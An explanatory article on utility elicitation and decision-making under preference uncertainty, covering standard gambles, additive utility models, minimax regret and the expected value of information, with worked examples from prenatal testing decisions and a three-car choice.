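# Learning an agent's utility function well enough to advise it or predict it

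## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Utility elicitation means asking an agent questions to learn how much it values the possible outcomes of a decision, usually so that an adviser can recommend an action. Related work infers these values from the agent's choices instead, often to predict what it will choose next. The agent may be a person or an AI system. The adviser or observer almost never fully learns what the agent wants, and much of the theory concerns how to act well with incomplete knowledge and how to tell when learning more would make no difference.

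Medical facts alone do not settle whether a woman should have a prenatal test. Two invasive tests, amniocentesis and chorionic villus sampling (CVS), can detect a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome in the fetus, with CVS available earlier in the pregnancy. Each test adds a small risk of miscarriage, which *Prenatal testing and screening for chromosomal abnormalities* (Baylor College of Medicine) puts at roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for amniocentesis and 0.2% to 0.5% for CVS. The chance of an abnormality rises with the mother's age. The woman is therefore weighing a small chance of miscarriage against a small chance of an undetected abnormality, and the right choice depends on how bad each would be for her.

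Clinicians long recommended prenatal testing to all women over 35, the age at which the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome was held to equal the risk that the procedure causes a miscarriage. This "equal risk" threshold is right only if the two outcomes are equally bad. Kuppermann and colleagues (2000) found that pregnant women tended to regard the birth of a child with Down's syndrome as the heavier burden, but that individuals differed profoundly. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, analysed a decision model of prenatal testing and found that the best course of action depended heavily on the patient's attitude to these two outcomes, so a universal recommendation rarely suits everyone. US guidance in Guideline Central's *Screening for Fetal Chromosomal Abnormalities* (2020) now recommends that clinicians discuss and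 offer testing to all pregnant women, whatever their age or risk, and every patient may decline. The decision is therefore the woman's, and whoever advises her has to find out what she wants.

### Utility, expected utility and the standard gamble

A utility function is a numerical scale of how much an agent values each outcome, such that the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If action d leads to outcome s with probability P(s | d), and u(s) is the utility of that outcome, then

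EU(d) = Σ P(s | d) · u(s),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

In a deliberately simplified version of the prenatal choice, testing swaps a 1-in-250 chance of an affected birth for a 1-in-250 chance of miscarriage, and every other case ends in a healthy birth with utility 1. If a woman assigns miscarriage a utility of 0.9 and an affected birth 0.5, her expected utility is 0.9996 with the test and 0.998 without it, so she should have it. A woman of the same age with the same risks, but with those two utilities reversed, should decline. The model that Chajewska and colleagues used also includes the decision whether to end the pregnancy after a positive result, and the effect of a loss on later pregnancies. Real patients' utilities differ by similar amounts. *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome* reports a mean utility of 0.76 for miscarriage, with a spread of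 ± 0.31. Women who wanted prenatal diagnosis rated miscarriage at 0.79 on average, and the birth of a child with Down's syndrome of unknown severity at 0.73.

A plain ranking of outcomes cannot supply such numbers, because averages of ranks are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option comes out ahead. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

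Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using lotteries. In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers the agent a choice between an outcome for sure and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The agent prefers the lottery when p is close to 1, prefers the sure outcome when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, that value of p is the utility of the sure outcome.

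The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere in between. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, and she is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75. Chajewska and colleagues describe a medical version, in which an interviewer asks the patient to imagine having a limiting health condition and to say whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer then varies p until the patient's answer changes.

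Von Neumann and Morgenstern also gave a reason to use expected utility. They showed that if an agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), prefers X to Z whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z (transitivity), and satisfies some further principles, then it acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything to do this. Real agents may not meet these conditions, and both completeness and transitivity have critics.

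The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale are conventions. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. In general, replacing u with a · u + b, for any positive a, leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged. Since preferences are the only evidence about the scale, no version can be identified as the true one, so utility has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in everyday use. Comparing utilities between people also requires further assumptions, because a traveller who adores Cardiff and one who merely dislikes it less than the other cities may answer every gamble identically.

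This freedom causes a problem for an adviser who averages over several candidate utility functions. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives an example with two options and two candidate functions. Tripling one function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it can reverse which option has the higher average utility. The candidates therefore have to share a scale. One way to ensure this is to give them all the same best and worst outcomes, with utilities fixed at 1 and 0.

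### Advising and predicting

An adviser can use a learned utility function to work out which action serves the agent best, and an observer can use it to forecast what the agent will do. These are the same task only when the agent never errs. Houlding draws the usual distinction between normative decision theory, which concerns the action a decision maker should take if she accepts certain axioms of preference, and descriptive theory, which draws on psychology to explain or predict what real people choose.

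Suppose a patient would do better, by her own values, to have a test, but she misreads the risks and declines it. An adviser who knows her utility function would be right to recommend the test, but a forecaster who knows only her utility function would wrongly predict that she will have it. The forecaster also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how utilities turn into choices, including how often the agent errs.

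Some economists would resist the distinction because they hold that preferences simply are patterns of choice, a view known as revealed preference theory. This view leaves little room for someone to choose against their own preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. Advice seems to require something like this second view, because an adviser who warns someone that she is about to choose badly by her own standards assumes that her values and her choice can differ.

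### Why the whole function is costly to learn

Chajewska and colleagues described each outcome of the prenatal decision by five attributes: the type of test (three possibilities), the status of the fetus (two), the loss of the pregnancy (three), what the woman knows about the fetus (three) and whether she can have a successful pregnancy later (two). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, removed the very unlikely ones and still had 66. Interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would last more than six hours. The adviser would have to repeat it with each new patient, because no expert can say what a stranger values.

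A long interview does not guarantee accurate answers either. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more likely after the first few questions, as people tire. Different elicitation techniques also produce very different results for the same person. People's answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is what a standard gamble is meant to locate.

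If the utility of an outcome is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few attributes, it can be described with fewer numbers. In the prenatal case, 27 could replace 108. But this structure is hard to find. Chajewska and Koller report that earlier researchers searched databases of elicited utilities for simple sums of this kind and seldom found them. Asking people directly how their values break down is also hard, because the value of one attribute often has no clear meaning until the others are fixed.

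### Why part of it is often enough

Suppose an adviser must recommend one of three cars to an agent who cares about speed and quiet. The agent puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on quiet, and the adviser knows only that w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Car A scores 1 for speed and 0 for quiet, so it is worth w to the agent. Car B scores 0 for speed and 1 for quiet, so it is worth 1 − w. Car C scores 0.6 on both, so it is worth 0.6 whatever w is.

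Option A is best when w is above 0.6. Option B is best when w is below 0.4, because 1 − w is then above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, C is best. So the recommendation depends only on which of these three ranges w falls in. An adviser who learns that w is above 0.6 can recommend A without finding out whether w is 0.65 or 0.95, although the exact value affects how much the agent gains.

In larger problems, an adviser also doesn't need to learn the whole utility function. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that the utilities of outcomes that cannot occur in a given situation do not affect the decision. If no clinic within reach performs CVS, nobody needs to ask a woman about outcomes that involve it. An adviser can also rule out dominated options, meaning those that some other option beats under every utility function still considered possible.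 For example, a fourth car always worth 0.5 would be dominated, since C beats it at every value of w.

Some differences are also too small to matter. At w = 0.61, A is the best option, but an agent who follows advice to choose C loses only 0.01 in utility. Boutilier points out that in such cases an adviser can safely ignore information if the effort of obtaining it outweighs the improvement it would make to the decision.

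All this depends on which options are available. If an option worth 0.8 replaces C, knowing that w is above 0.6 is no longer enough to tell whether A is best. So an observer who wants to predict choices from new sets of options may need to know w much more precisely than an adviser making a single recommendation.

### Where the ideas came from

The practice of valuing information by how much it improves a decision goes back to *Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966). Howard was dissatisfied with Claude Shannon's measure of information because it depends only on probabilities. If losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. Howard proposed valuing information by how much a decision maker should pay a clairvoyant to remove an uncertainty.

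His example was a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. If a clairvoyant told the company its cost before it bid, expected profit would rise by 1/96, whereas learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much. This is because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract, and can bid just below the rival when winning is profitable. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate values. No real investigation of these quantities can be worth more than complete knowledge of them.

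Howard's company knew it wanted profit and was uncertain only about the world. In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot described an agent that is unsure of its own preferences. It holds a probability distribution over the utility functions it might have and updates that distribution as it tries things. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) later wrote in *Adaptive Utility* that the usual theory lets a decision maker revise probabilities in the light of new information but has no way to revise utilities. Houlding gives the everyday example of a test drive. A buyer who already knew how much she would like the car would have no reason to drive it first.

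For a single decision, the theory recommends the same action as treating the agent's expected preferences as its actual ones. The recommendations can differ when more decisions will follow, because the agent may benefit from choosing something unfamiliar to learn from it. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of three years of American detergent purchases, in which a model where households weigh what they might learn from a new brand did slightly better than one where they consider only the next purchase.

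Cyert and DeGroot thought the idea might also explain the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries that many people make and that no fixed utility function can reproduce. Houlding objects that this explanation would work only if people learned something about their own tastes merely from being offered the lotteries, and the objection seems right.

Around 2000, a group of computer scientists at Stanford applied the same mathematics to somebody else's preferences. Chajewska and colleagues treated a patient's utility for each outcome as a random variable, an unknown number with a probability distribution. Medical centres had already collected databases of earlier patients' utilities, and Chajewska and Koller showed how to estimate the distribution from them, allowing for groups of patients with different values. The team's program started from this distribution for each new patient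 and narrowed it using her answers, choosing its questions one at a time and often needing only a few. In Cyert and DeGroot's theory an agent learns what it likes by trying things, whereas here the patient may already know what she wants and her adviser is uncertain.

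## Choosing an action while the utilities are uncertain

The Stanford team represented its uncertainty about a patient's utility function as a probability distribution. An adviser can instead keep the set of utility functions that her answers have not ruled out, without assigning them probabilities. Each representation needs its own rule for choosing an action, and the rules can lead to different recommendations.

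### Distributions and feasible sets

If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a utility function for n outcomes is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. A probability distribution over such lists can represent rough knowledge, such as that a woman's utility for a miscarriage is probably near 0.8. It can also represent how the utilities of different outcomes are related. For example, a woman who gives a miscarriage a low utility probably gives later infertility a low one too.

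A convenient choice is a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions and cut off at 0 and 1. But a single Gaussian describes a population with two distinct groups poorly, because it puts most of its probability between them, where there may be hardly anyone. Chajewska and colleagues therefore used a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum with one Gaussian for each group. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely. A cruder method is to keep a large sample of possible utility functions and compute averages over it.

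Chajewska and Koller fitted a mixture of this kind to interviews with women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 completed the whole interview, which covered 22 outcomes. Models with three groups of women, the largest number tried, scored best. The fitted distribution serves as the prior for a new patient and also helps to catch mistakes. If a woman's answers put her far from all the groups, the interviewer can ask a few extra questions to find out whether her values are unusual or she misunderstood something.

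Each answer updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Suppose the patient says she prefers an outcome for sure to a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome. If the adviser trusts the answer completely, they delete the part of the distribution where that outcome has utility below 0.5 and scale up the rest so that it totals 1. If she might have answered wrongly, they shrink that part instead of deleting it. The result is no longer a bell curve. Boutilier points out that every fallible answer splits each component of a mixture into two truncated pieces, so ten answers would turn one component into 1,024. The adviser therefore has to replace the pieces with a simpler mixture from time to time.

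A feasible set contains every utility function consistent with the agent's answers so far, without assigning probabilities to them. An answer to a standard gamble bounds one utility, such as u(s) ≥ 0.5, while a yes to "do you prefer s to t?" gives u(s) ≥ u(t). Both are linear constraints, so the set is a region with flat sides, and each answer removes part of it. In the three-car example, the set starts as all values of w from 0 to 1. If the agent prefers A to C, only the values above 0.6 remain.

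### Additive structure

Neither description is of much use if it has to cover 108 unrelated numbers. Most practical methods therefore assume that the utility function has some structure. In an additive utility function, each attribute makes its own contribution to the total:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here vᵢ scores the possible values of attribute i from 0 to 1, and the weight λᵢ is that attribute's importance. In *2534 Lecture 3*, Boutilier (2014) describes a buyer who puts weight 0.2 on colour, 0.3 on body style and 0.5 on engine power. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1, 1 and 0.7, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. Three colours, four body styles and three engines make 36 possible cars, but ten scores and three weights are enough to calculate all their utilities.

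This works only if the buyer doesn't care how the attributes are combined. She must be indifferent between an even chance of a red two-door or a grey wagon and an even chance of a red wagon or a grey two-door, since both lotteries give her the same chance of red and the same chance of two doors. If she is, then

u(red two-door) = u(red wagon) + u(grey two-door) − u(grey wagon).

The utility of any combination can therefore be calculated by starting with the utility of a grey wagon and adding the effect of changing each attribute separately. Boutilier's notes use this step to show that a utility function must be additive if the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries in every such pair. A buyer who likes red only on sports cars would not meet this condition.

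A generalized additive utility function is a sum of terms that may each depend on several attributes, and the same attribute may appear in more than one term. In an example from Boutilier, one term covers colour and number of doors, and another covers number of doors and power. The function can therefore represent a buyer who prefers red to blue on a two-door car but blue to red on a four-door.

The extra freedom makes the terms harder to ask about. Suppose a red two-door car with 280 horsepower has utility 10. This could be 6 from colour and doors plus 4 from doors and power, or 9 plus 1, and the buyer's preferences stay the same as long as the other entries change to match. Her preferences therefore don't determine how much utility comes from colour and doors alone. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) deals with this by holding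 the neighbouring attributes at reference values. For example, the interviewer asks about colour and doors assuming the engine has 280 horsepower. A few questions about complete cars then determine the weights.

The 27 parameters of the prenatal model come from a sum of this kind. One breakdown that gives this total has a term for the type of test (3 values), a term for pregnancy loss and future pregnancy (3 × 2 = 6), and a term for pregnancy loss, the status of the fetus and what the woman knows about it (3 × 2 × 3 = 18). Only 23 of these 27 parameters are free, because amounts can move between terms as just described.

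It is less certain whether real patients' values have this structure. When Chajewska and Koller searched for it in their data, models that gave each group of women its own structure scored better than models with one structure for everybody. Some of the connections they found make sense, such as one between pregnancy loss and future pregnancy, but the sample was small, at 51 women. They also tested the method on artificial data with two groups and only 12 outcomes. With 10 to 100 samples, it always produced one fully additive group and one with no structure, whatever the true structure was. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 samples to get the structure right or nearly right.

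### Acting on average utilities

Suppose the adviser has a distribution and must make a recommendation without asking anything else. The adviser doesn't know the utility function u, so they average the expected utility of each action d over the distribution, writing E for this average:

E[Σ P(s | d) · u(s)] = Σ P(s | d) · E[u(s)].

The two sides are equal because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. So the adviser can choose as if each unknown utility were equal to its mean. If both the weights and the scores in an additive model are uncertain, the adviser needs the mean of each product λᵢvᵢ, which may differ from the product of the means.

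In the car example the mean of w is 0.5, so A and B each have an average utility of 0.5, and C has 0.6. The adviser should therefore recommend C, even though it is the best car for only one in five of the agents the adviser might be facing, those with w between 0.4 and 0.6. The others would be better off with A or B, but the adviser doesn't know which.

Only the mean affects this choice. An adviser who was certain that w was 0.5 would recommend C, and so would one who thought that w was either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two differ in how much they stand to lose by not knowing more. Expected loss measures this. It is the regret of an action under each utility function, averaged over the distribution:

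EL(d) = E[ max over d′ of EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u) ],

where EU(d, u) is the expected utility of d under u. For the adviser who is certain, C has an expected loss of 0. For the one who thinks w is 0 or 1, C always falls short of the best car by 0.4.

When w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an adviser who knew it could always recommend the best car. That car would be worth 0.8 on average when w is below 0.4 or above 0.6, and 0.6 in between. The average utility with full knowledge is therefore

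0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Recommending C without knowing w gives an expected utility of 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.16, compared with a loss of 0.26 for A or B. The action with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected loss, because the utility available with full knowledge doesn't depend on which action the adviser recommends. The 0.16 is also the expected gain from having Howard's clairvoyant reveal w, so asking questions about w can't improve the decision by more than 0.16 on average.

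In larger problems the adviser usually can't work this out exactly, because that requires finding the region of utility functions in which each action is best. Chajewska and colleagues estimate it by randomly sampling utility functions from the current distribution. For each one, their program finds the best strategy and records how much worse the current recommendation would be.

The same kind of loss can show which differences between people matter. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) sorted women's utility functions into clusters before any new patient arrived. As Boutilier's notes describe it, the distance between two women was the utility each would lose by following the strategy that was best for the other, averaged over the pair. Two women with very different utilities could still be close together if the same strategy suited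 both. Of the 18 strategies in the prenatal model, only four were best for anyone in the database.

### Regret and minimax regret

An adviser that knows only the feasible set of utility functions has no average utilities with which to compare options. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) proposes looking at the worst case, which it defines in three steps. U is the set of utility functions still possible, and u(x) is the utility of choosing option x.

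The pairwise regret of choosing x when x′ was available is the most that x′ could be better by:

R(x, x′, U) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)].

The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option:

MR(x, U) = max over x′ of R(x, x′, U).

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose maximum regret is smallest:

x* = the x that minimises MR(x, U).

We can picture this as a game in which the adviser picks an option and an adversary then picks the utility function in U that makes that option look as bad as possible.

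In the car example, the regrets at three values of w are:

| Option | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth w | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, worth 1 − w | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, worth 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The largest regrets occur at the ends of the range, so the adviser should choose C. The agent will then lose at most 0.4, whatever w turns out to be.

Boutilier and colleagues use "regret" to measure how far a recommendation might fall short because the adviser doesn't know the agent's utilities. The term doesn't refer to the agent's feelings here, as it does in some economics. Economists have used regret to explain why people break the rules of expected utility, by supposing that they dread having made the wrong choice.

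An adviser can apply the rule to products with many possible configurations. In a small example, a product has four yes-or-no features, and constraints leave five feasible configurations. The adviser knows each part of the utility function only to within a range, such as 9 to 17. The maximum regrets of the five configurations are 7, 10, 15, 15 and 18, so the adviser should recommend the first, which has the lowest.

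Additive structure helps here as well. If two configurations have the same values for all the attributes in one term, that term contributes nothing to the regret between them, however uncertain it is. An adviser choosing between two red cars doesn't need to know how much the buyer likes red. When the adviser has separate bounds on each term, the maximum regret between two configurations is the sum of the largest possible differences in the terms where they differ. An answer to a comparison question constrains several terms jointly, and finding the maximum regret then takes a more general optimisation.

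All of this requires numerical utilities. A complete ranking would be enough to choose the best option if each option's outcome were certain. But if the adviser knows only that some other option might be better, it can't tell from a ranking how much the agent could lose, and so can't judge whether another question is worth asking.

### Where the rules disagree

An older and more pessimistic rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible utility is highest. In the car example it also leads to C, because A and B could be worth 0 while C is always worth 0.6. But maximin gives poor advice in other cases. Suppose the only options are A and a bad car D, which is worth 0.2 whatever w is. An adviser using maximin would recommend D, because A might be worth 0. Minimax regret leads to A, because the agent would give up at most 0.2 by choosing A but could give up 0.8 by choosing D.

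If car B also goes on sale, the maximum regret of A rises from 0.2 to 1, because at w = 0 the agent could now have had B. B also has a maximum regret of 1, while D stays at 0.8, so an adviser using minimax regret should switch from A to D. This switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how the other options rank against each other.

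If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, A and B have average utilities of 0.5 and D has 0.2, so an adviser acting on average utilities would prefer A or B to D. D is never the best car, because at every value of w either A or B is worth at least 0.5. Tossing a coin between A and B would give an expected utility of 0.5 at every value of w and a maximum regret of only 0.5. Allowing coin tosses would therefore stop minimax regret from leading to D, although few people would want a doctor to choose their treatment at random.

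The rules can diverge even further. Boutilier's earlier lecture notes, *2534 Lecture 2*, contain a table of four actions whose values depend on an unknown state of the world. Treating the four states as four candidate utility functions, and adding the averages for the case where they are equally likely, gives:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | Average | Worst | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
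| P | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

P has the highest average, Q has the best worst case, and S has the lowest maximum regret. An extreme optimist, who looks only at each option's highest possible utility, would choose R. A sensible adviser would have to decide what kind of mistake matters most before recommending any of them.

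### The scale problem

An average over candidate utility functions depends on the scale of each candidate, as in Houlding's example of tripling one of them. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines this problem in general. Expected expected utility is an average taken twice, over outcomes and then over utility functions. Boutilier warns that decisions based on it depend on exactly how each utility function is written down. The same is true of predictions if the observer makes them by averaging over the utility functions the agent might have.

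Suppose that with probability 0.6 the agent values only A, with utility 1, and with probability 0.4 it values only B, also with utility 1. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the adviser should choose A. Now suppose we double the second utility function, so that B has utility 2. The function still represents the same preferences, but the average utility of B is now 0.8, so the adviser should choose B.

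Decision rules that don't use probabilities can also depend on how the utilities are scaled. On the original scales, A and B both have a maximum regret of 1, so minimizing maximum regret leaves them tied. After the doubling, B is the better choice by this rule. Its maximum regret is still 1, while A's is 2 because the agent might be the one who values B. Maximin is even more sensitive, because adding a constant to one candidate's utilities can change which option has the best worst case, though it changes neither the regrets nor the order of the averages.

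The usual solution is to fix common best and worst outcomes. For the prenatal decision, *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* used a healthy pregnancy and a healthy baby, with the woman knowing throughout that the baby was unaffected, as the best outcome and the woman's death as the worst. In the car example, a car scoring 1 for both speed and quiet would be worth w + (1 − w) = 1 to every agent, and a car scoring 0 for both would be worth 0. The candidate utility functions therefore already share a scale, even though neither car is for sale.

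The average has a concrete meaning when every candidate utility function assigns 1 to the same best outcome and 0 to the same worst outcome. If an action has expected utility 0.7 under one candidate, an agent with that function is indifferent between the action and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. Suppose the adviser thinks two candidates are equally likely, and the action scores 0.7 under one and 0.9 under the other. Replacing the action with the matching lottery in each case gives an overall 0.8 chance of the best outcome. The action with the highest average utility is therefore the one equivalent to the highest chance of the best outcome, and a higher chance is better under both candidates.

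This solution rests on two assumptions. The first is that the same outcomes are best and worst under every candidate utility function, which would fail if a woman might consider some other outcome worse than her own death. The second is that the gap between best and worst counts equally whichever candidate is correct. The agent's choices cannot test this second assumption, because stretching her whole utility scale leaves her preferences unchanged. It seems reasonable when the endpoints are a healthy child and death, but less so when they are the best and worst cars in a showroom, since some people don't much care what they drive.

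Other ways of fixing the scale are just as natural and can lead to different decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes two standard ways to scale a utility function that is a weighted sum, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Switching between them only stretches or shrinks an agent's whole scale, so it doesn't matter when the agent's preferences are known, but it can matter when the adviser averages over possible preferences. Suppose w is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. If the weights add up to 1, A has an average utility of 0.625 and C has 0.6. If their squares add up to 1, an agent with w = 0.5 has a weight of about 0.71 on each attribute. A then averages about 0.780 and C about 0.786, so the adviser should switch to C.

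Money can also serve as a common unit. In his 2002 paper, Boutilier tells readers worried about the issue to think of utilities as sums of money. This works well for a company choosing suppliers, which would value a saved dollar about the same whatever its other preferences were. It works less well for prenatal testing, where an extra dollar might matter far more to one woman than to another.

### Prior knowledge or a guarantee

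The argument for using a probability distribution is that an adviser should use what they know about the population. Suppose records of earlier customers suggest that w is 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Car A then has an average utility of 0.72, against 0.6 for C, and an expected loss of 0.1, against 0.22 for C, so the adviser should recommend A. Minimax regret still leads to C, because the agent could lose as much as 1 with A but at most 0.4 with C. It would do so even if the chance that w was 0 were one in a million. Many Bayesians therefore consider the rule too cautious, and suggest that an adviser without records should estimate the probabilities as well as they can.

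Boutilier and colleagues reply that such estimates are hard to make well. A distribution over the utility functions of a varied group of users is complicated, and working with it usually requires approximations that weaken the case that this is the correct method. Bounds are easier to obtain and keep up to date. They also give a guarantee that holds for the person receiving the advice, whereas a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average can still leave that person with a large loss. They report that this has been a point of contention in procurement, where clients don't want to "leave money on the table" and want a firm limit on how much they might be missing, even if the odds of missing much are low.

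Maximum regret also limits expected loss. An average can't be larger than the largest value being averaged, so if an option has a maximum regret of 0.4, its expected loss is at most 0.4 under any prior that gives no probability to utility functions outside the feasible set. In the original car example, C's expected loss is 0.16, which is within that limit. Boutilier and colleagues add that the rule's pessimism matters less when the adviser can keep asking questions, because in their experiments relatively few questions made the maximum regret very low.

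The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the agent's true utility function. One wrong answer can exclude that function, and then the real loss may exceed the stated maximum. A prior has a similar weakness if the new patient is unlike the people in the database, but her answers can correct a prior that gives some probability to unusual values.

The population argument seems decisive when one adviser serves many similar people and has good records of what they wanted. A clinic that followed minimax regret would give most of its patients worse advice to protect a few whose values it had rarely seen. The argument for a guarantee is strongest when the decision is important, the client is unusual and nobody has relevant data. An adviser can also use both criteria, by choosing the action with the highest average utility and telling the client its maximum regret. In the example with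 customer records, the adviser would recommend A but warn the buyer that her regret could be as high as 1 if she cares only about quiet, which is a good reason to ask her about noise before she pays.

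## Asking the question with the highest value of information

An adviser who can ask only a few questions should choose the ones most likely to improve the recommendation. The usual measure is the expected value of information (EVOI), which is how much the adviser expects the answer to increase the utility of the recommended action. Howard proposed valuing information by its effect on a decision, and EVOI applies that idea to questions about what an agent wants.

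### What an answer is worth

Suppose a question q has several possible answers r, and the adviser's current distribution gives each one a probability P(r). After hearing an answer, the adviser updates the distribution and recommends whichever action now has the highest average utility. The value of the question is

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · max over d of EU(d | r) − max over d of EU(d),

where EU(d) is the average utility of action d under the current distribution, and EU(d | r) is its average utility after the answer r.

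In the car example, the adviser could ask "do you prefer A or B?" The answer reveals whether w is above 0.5, because A is worth w and B is worth 1 − w. Without an answer, the adviser recommends C, which is worth 0.6. If the agent says A, then w lies between 0.5 and 1, so A is worth 0.75 on average and the adviser should recommend it. If she says B, the adviser should recommend B, which is then also worth 0.75 on average. The EVOI is therefore 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15.

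Full knowledge of w would raise the expected utility to 0.76, so this one question leaves an expected loss of only 0.01, even though it narrows w only to half its range. The remaining loss comes from agents with w between 0.4 and 0.6, who would be slightly better off with C.

The expected value of information (EVOI) can't be negative, because the adviser can ignore the answer and keep the current recommendation. It is zero if that recommendation remains best after every possible answer. It also equals the average fall in expected loss, because asking a question doesn't change the average utility achievable with full knowledge.

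The formula is myopic, meaning it values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier points out that this can lead to the wrong question, because it leaves out what later questions could add. Most methods are myopic anyway, since considering every possible sequence of questions and answers takes far too much computation.

### Value and information gain

A common alternative is to ask the question with the highest information gain, which is how much the adviser expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty, measured in bits:

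IG(q) = H(u) − Σ P(r) · H(u | r).

Here H is entropy, Shannon's measure of how spread out a distribution is, and u is the unknown utility function. If the agent never makes mistakes, the information gain of a yes-or-no question depends only on how predictable the answer is. The gain is one bit when both answers are equally likely and less otherwise.

"Is w above 0.5?" therefore yields one bit. So does "is w more than 0.25 away from 0.5?", but this question has an EVOI of zero. A yes means that w is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and a no means that it is between 0.25 and 0.75. Either way, the average of w is still 0.5, so A and B are each worth 0.5 on average and the adviser recommends C.

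A question can also be worth asking when it provides little information. Nine agents in ten would answer no to "is w above 0.9?", so the question yields only 0.47 bits. But a yes would switch the recommendation from C to A, which would then be worth 0.95 on average, 0.35 more than C. The chance of a yes is one in ten, so the EVOI is 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035.

A question can still yield information when the agent's mistakes have reduced its EVOI to zero. If she names the wrong car 10% of the time when choosing between A and B, the EVOI of the question falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the information gain from 1 bit to 0.53. If she is wrong 30% of the time, the information gain is still 0.12 bits, but the EVOI is zero because the car she names is worth 0.6 on average, no better than C.

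Information gain makes more sense when the adviser doesn't know which decisions will follow. Suppose the adviser has already learned that w is above 0.5, and then an option worth 0.8 replaces C. A has an average utility of 0.75, so the adviser would recommend the new option. Asking whether w is more than 0.25 away from 0.5 now amounts to asking whether it is above 0.75. If the answer is yes, the adviser would switch to A, worth 0.875 on average, so the question that had no value before now has an EVOI of 0.0375. An adviser who expects many unfamiliar choices can't calculate EVOI for all of them, but narrowing down w in any way will probably help with some.

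Information gain is also often easier to compute. To find the EVOI of a question, a program has to update the distribution for each possible answer and search all the actions again. With 1,000 products there are about half a million pairs to ask about, and each pair requires two updates and two searches. To find the information gain, a program can instead take the uncertainty about the answer and subtract the average uncertainty about it that would remain if the utility function were known. This requires only the probability of each answer under each candidate utility function.

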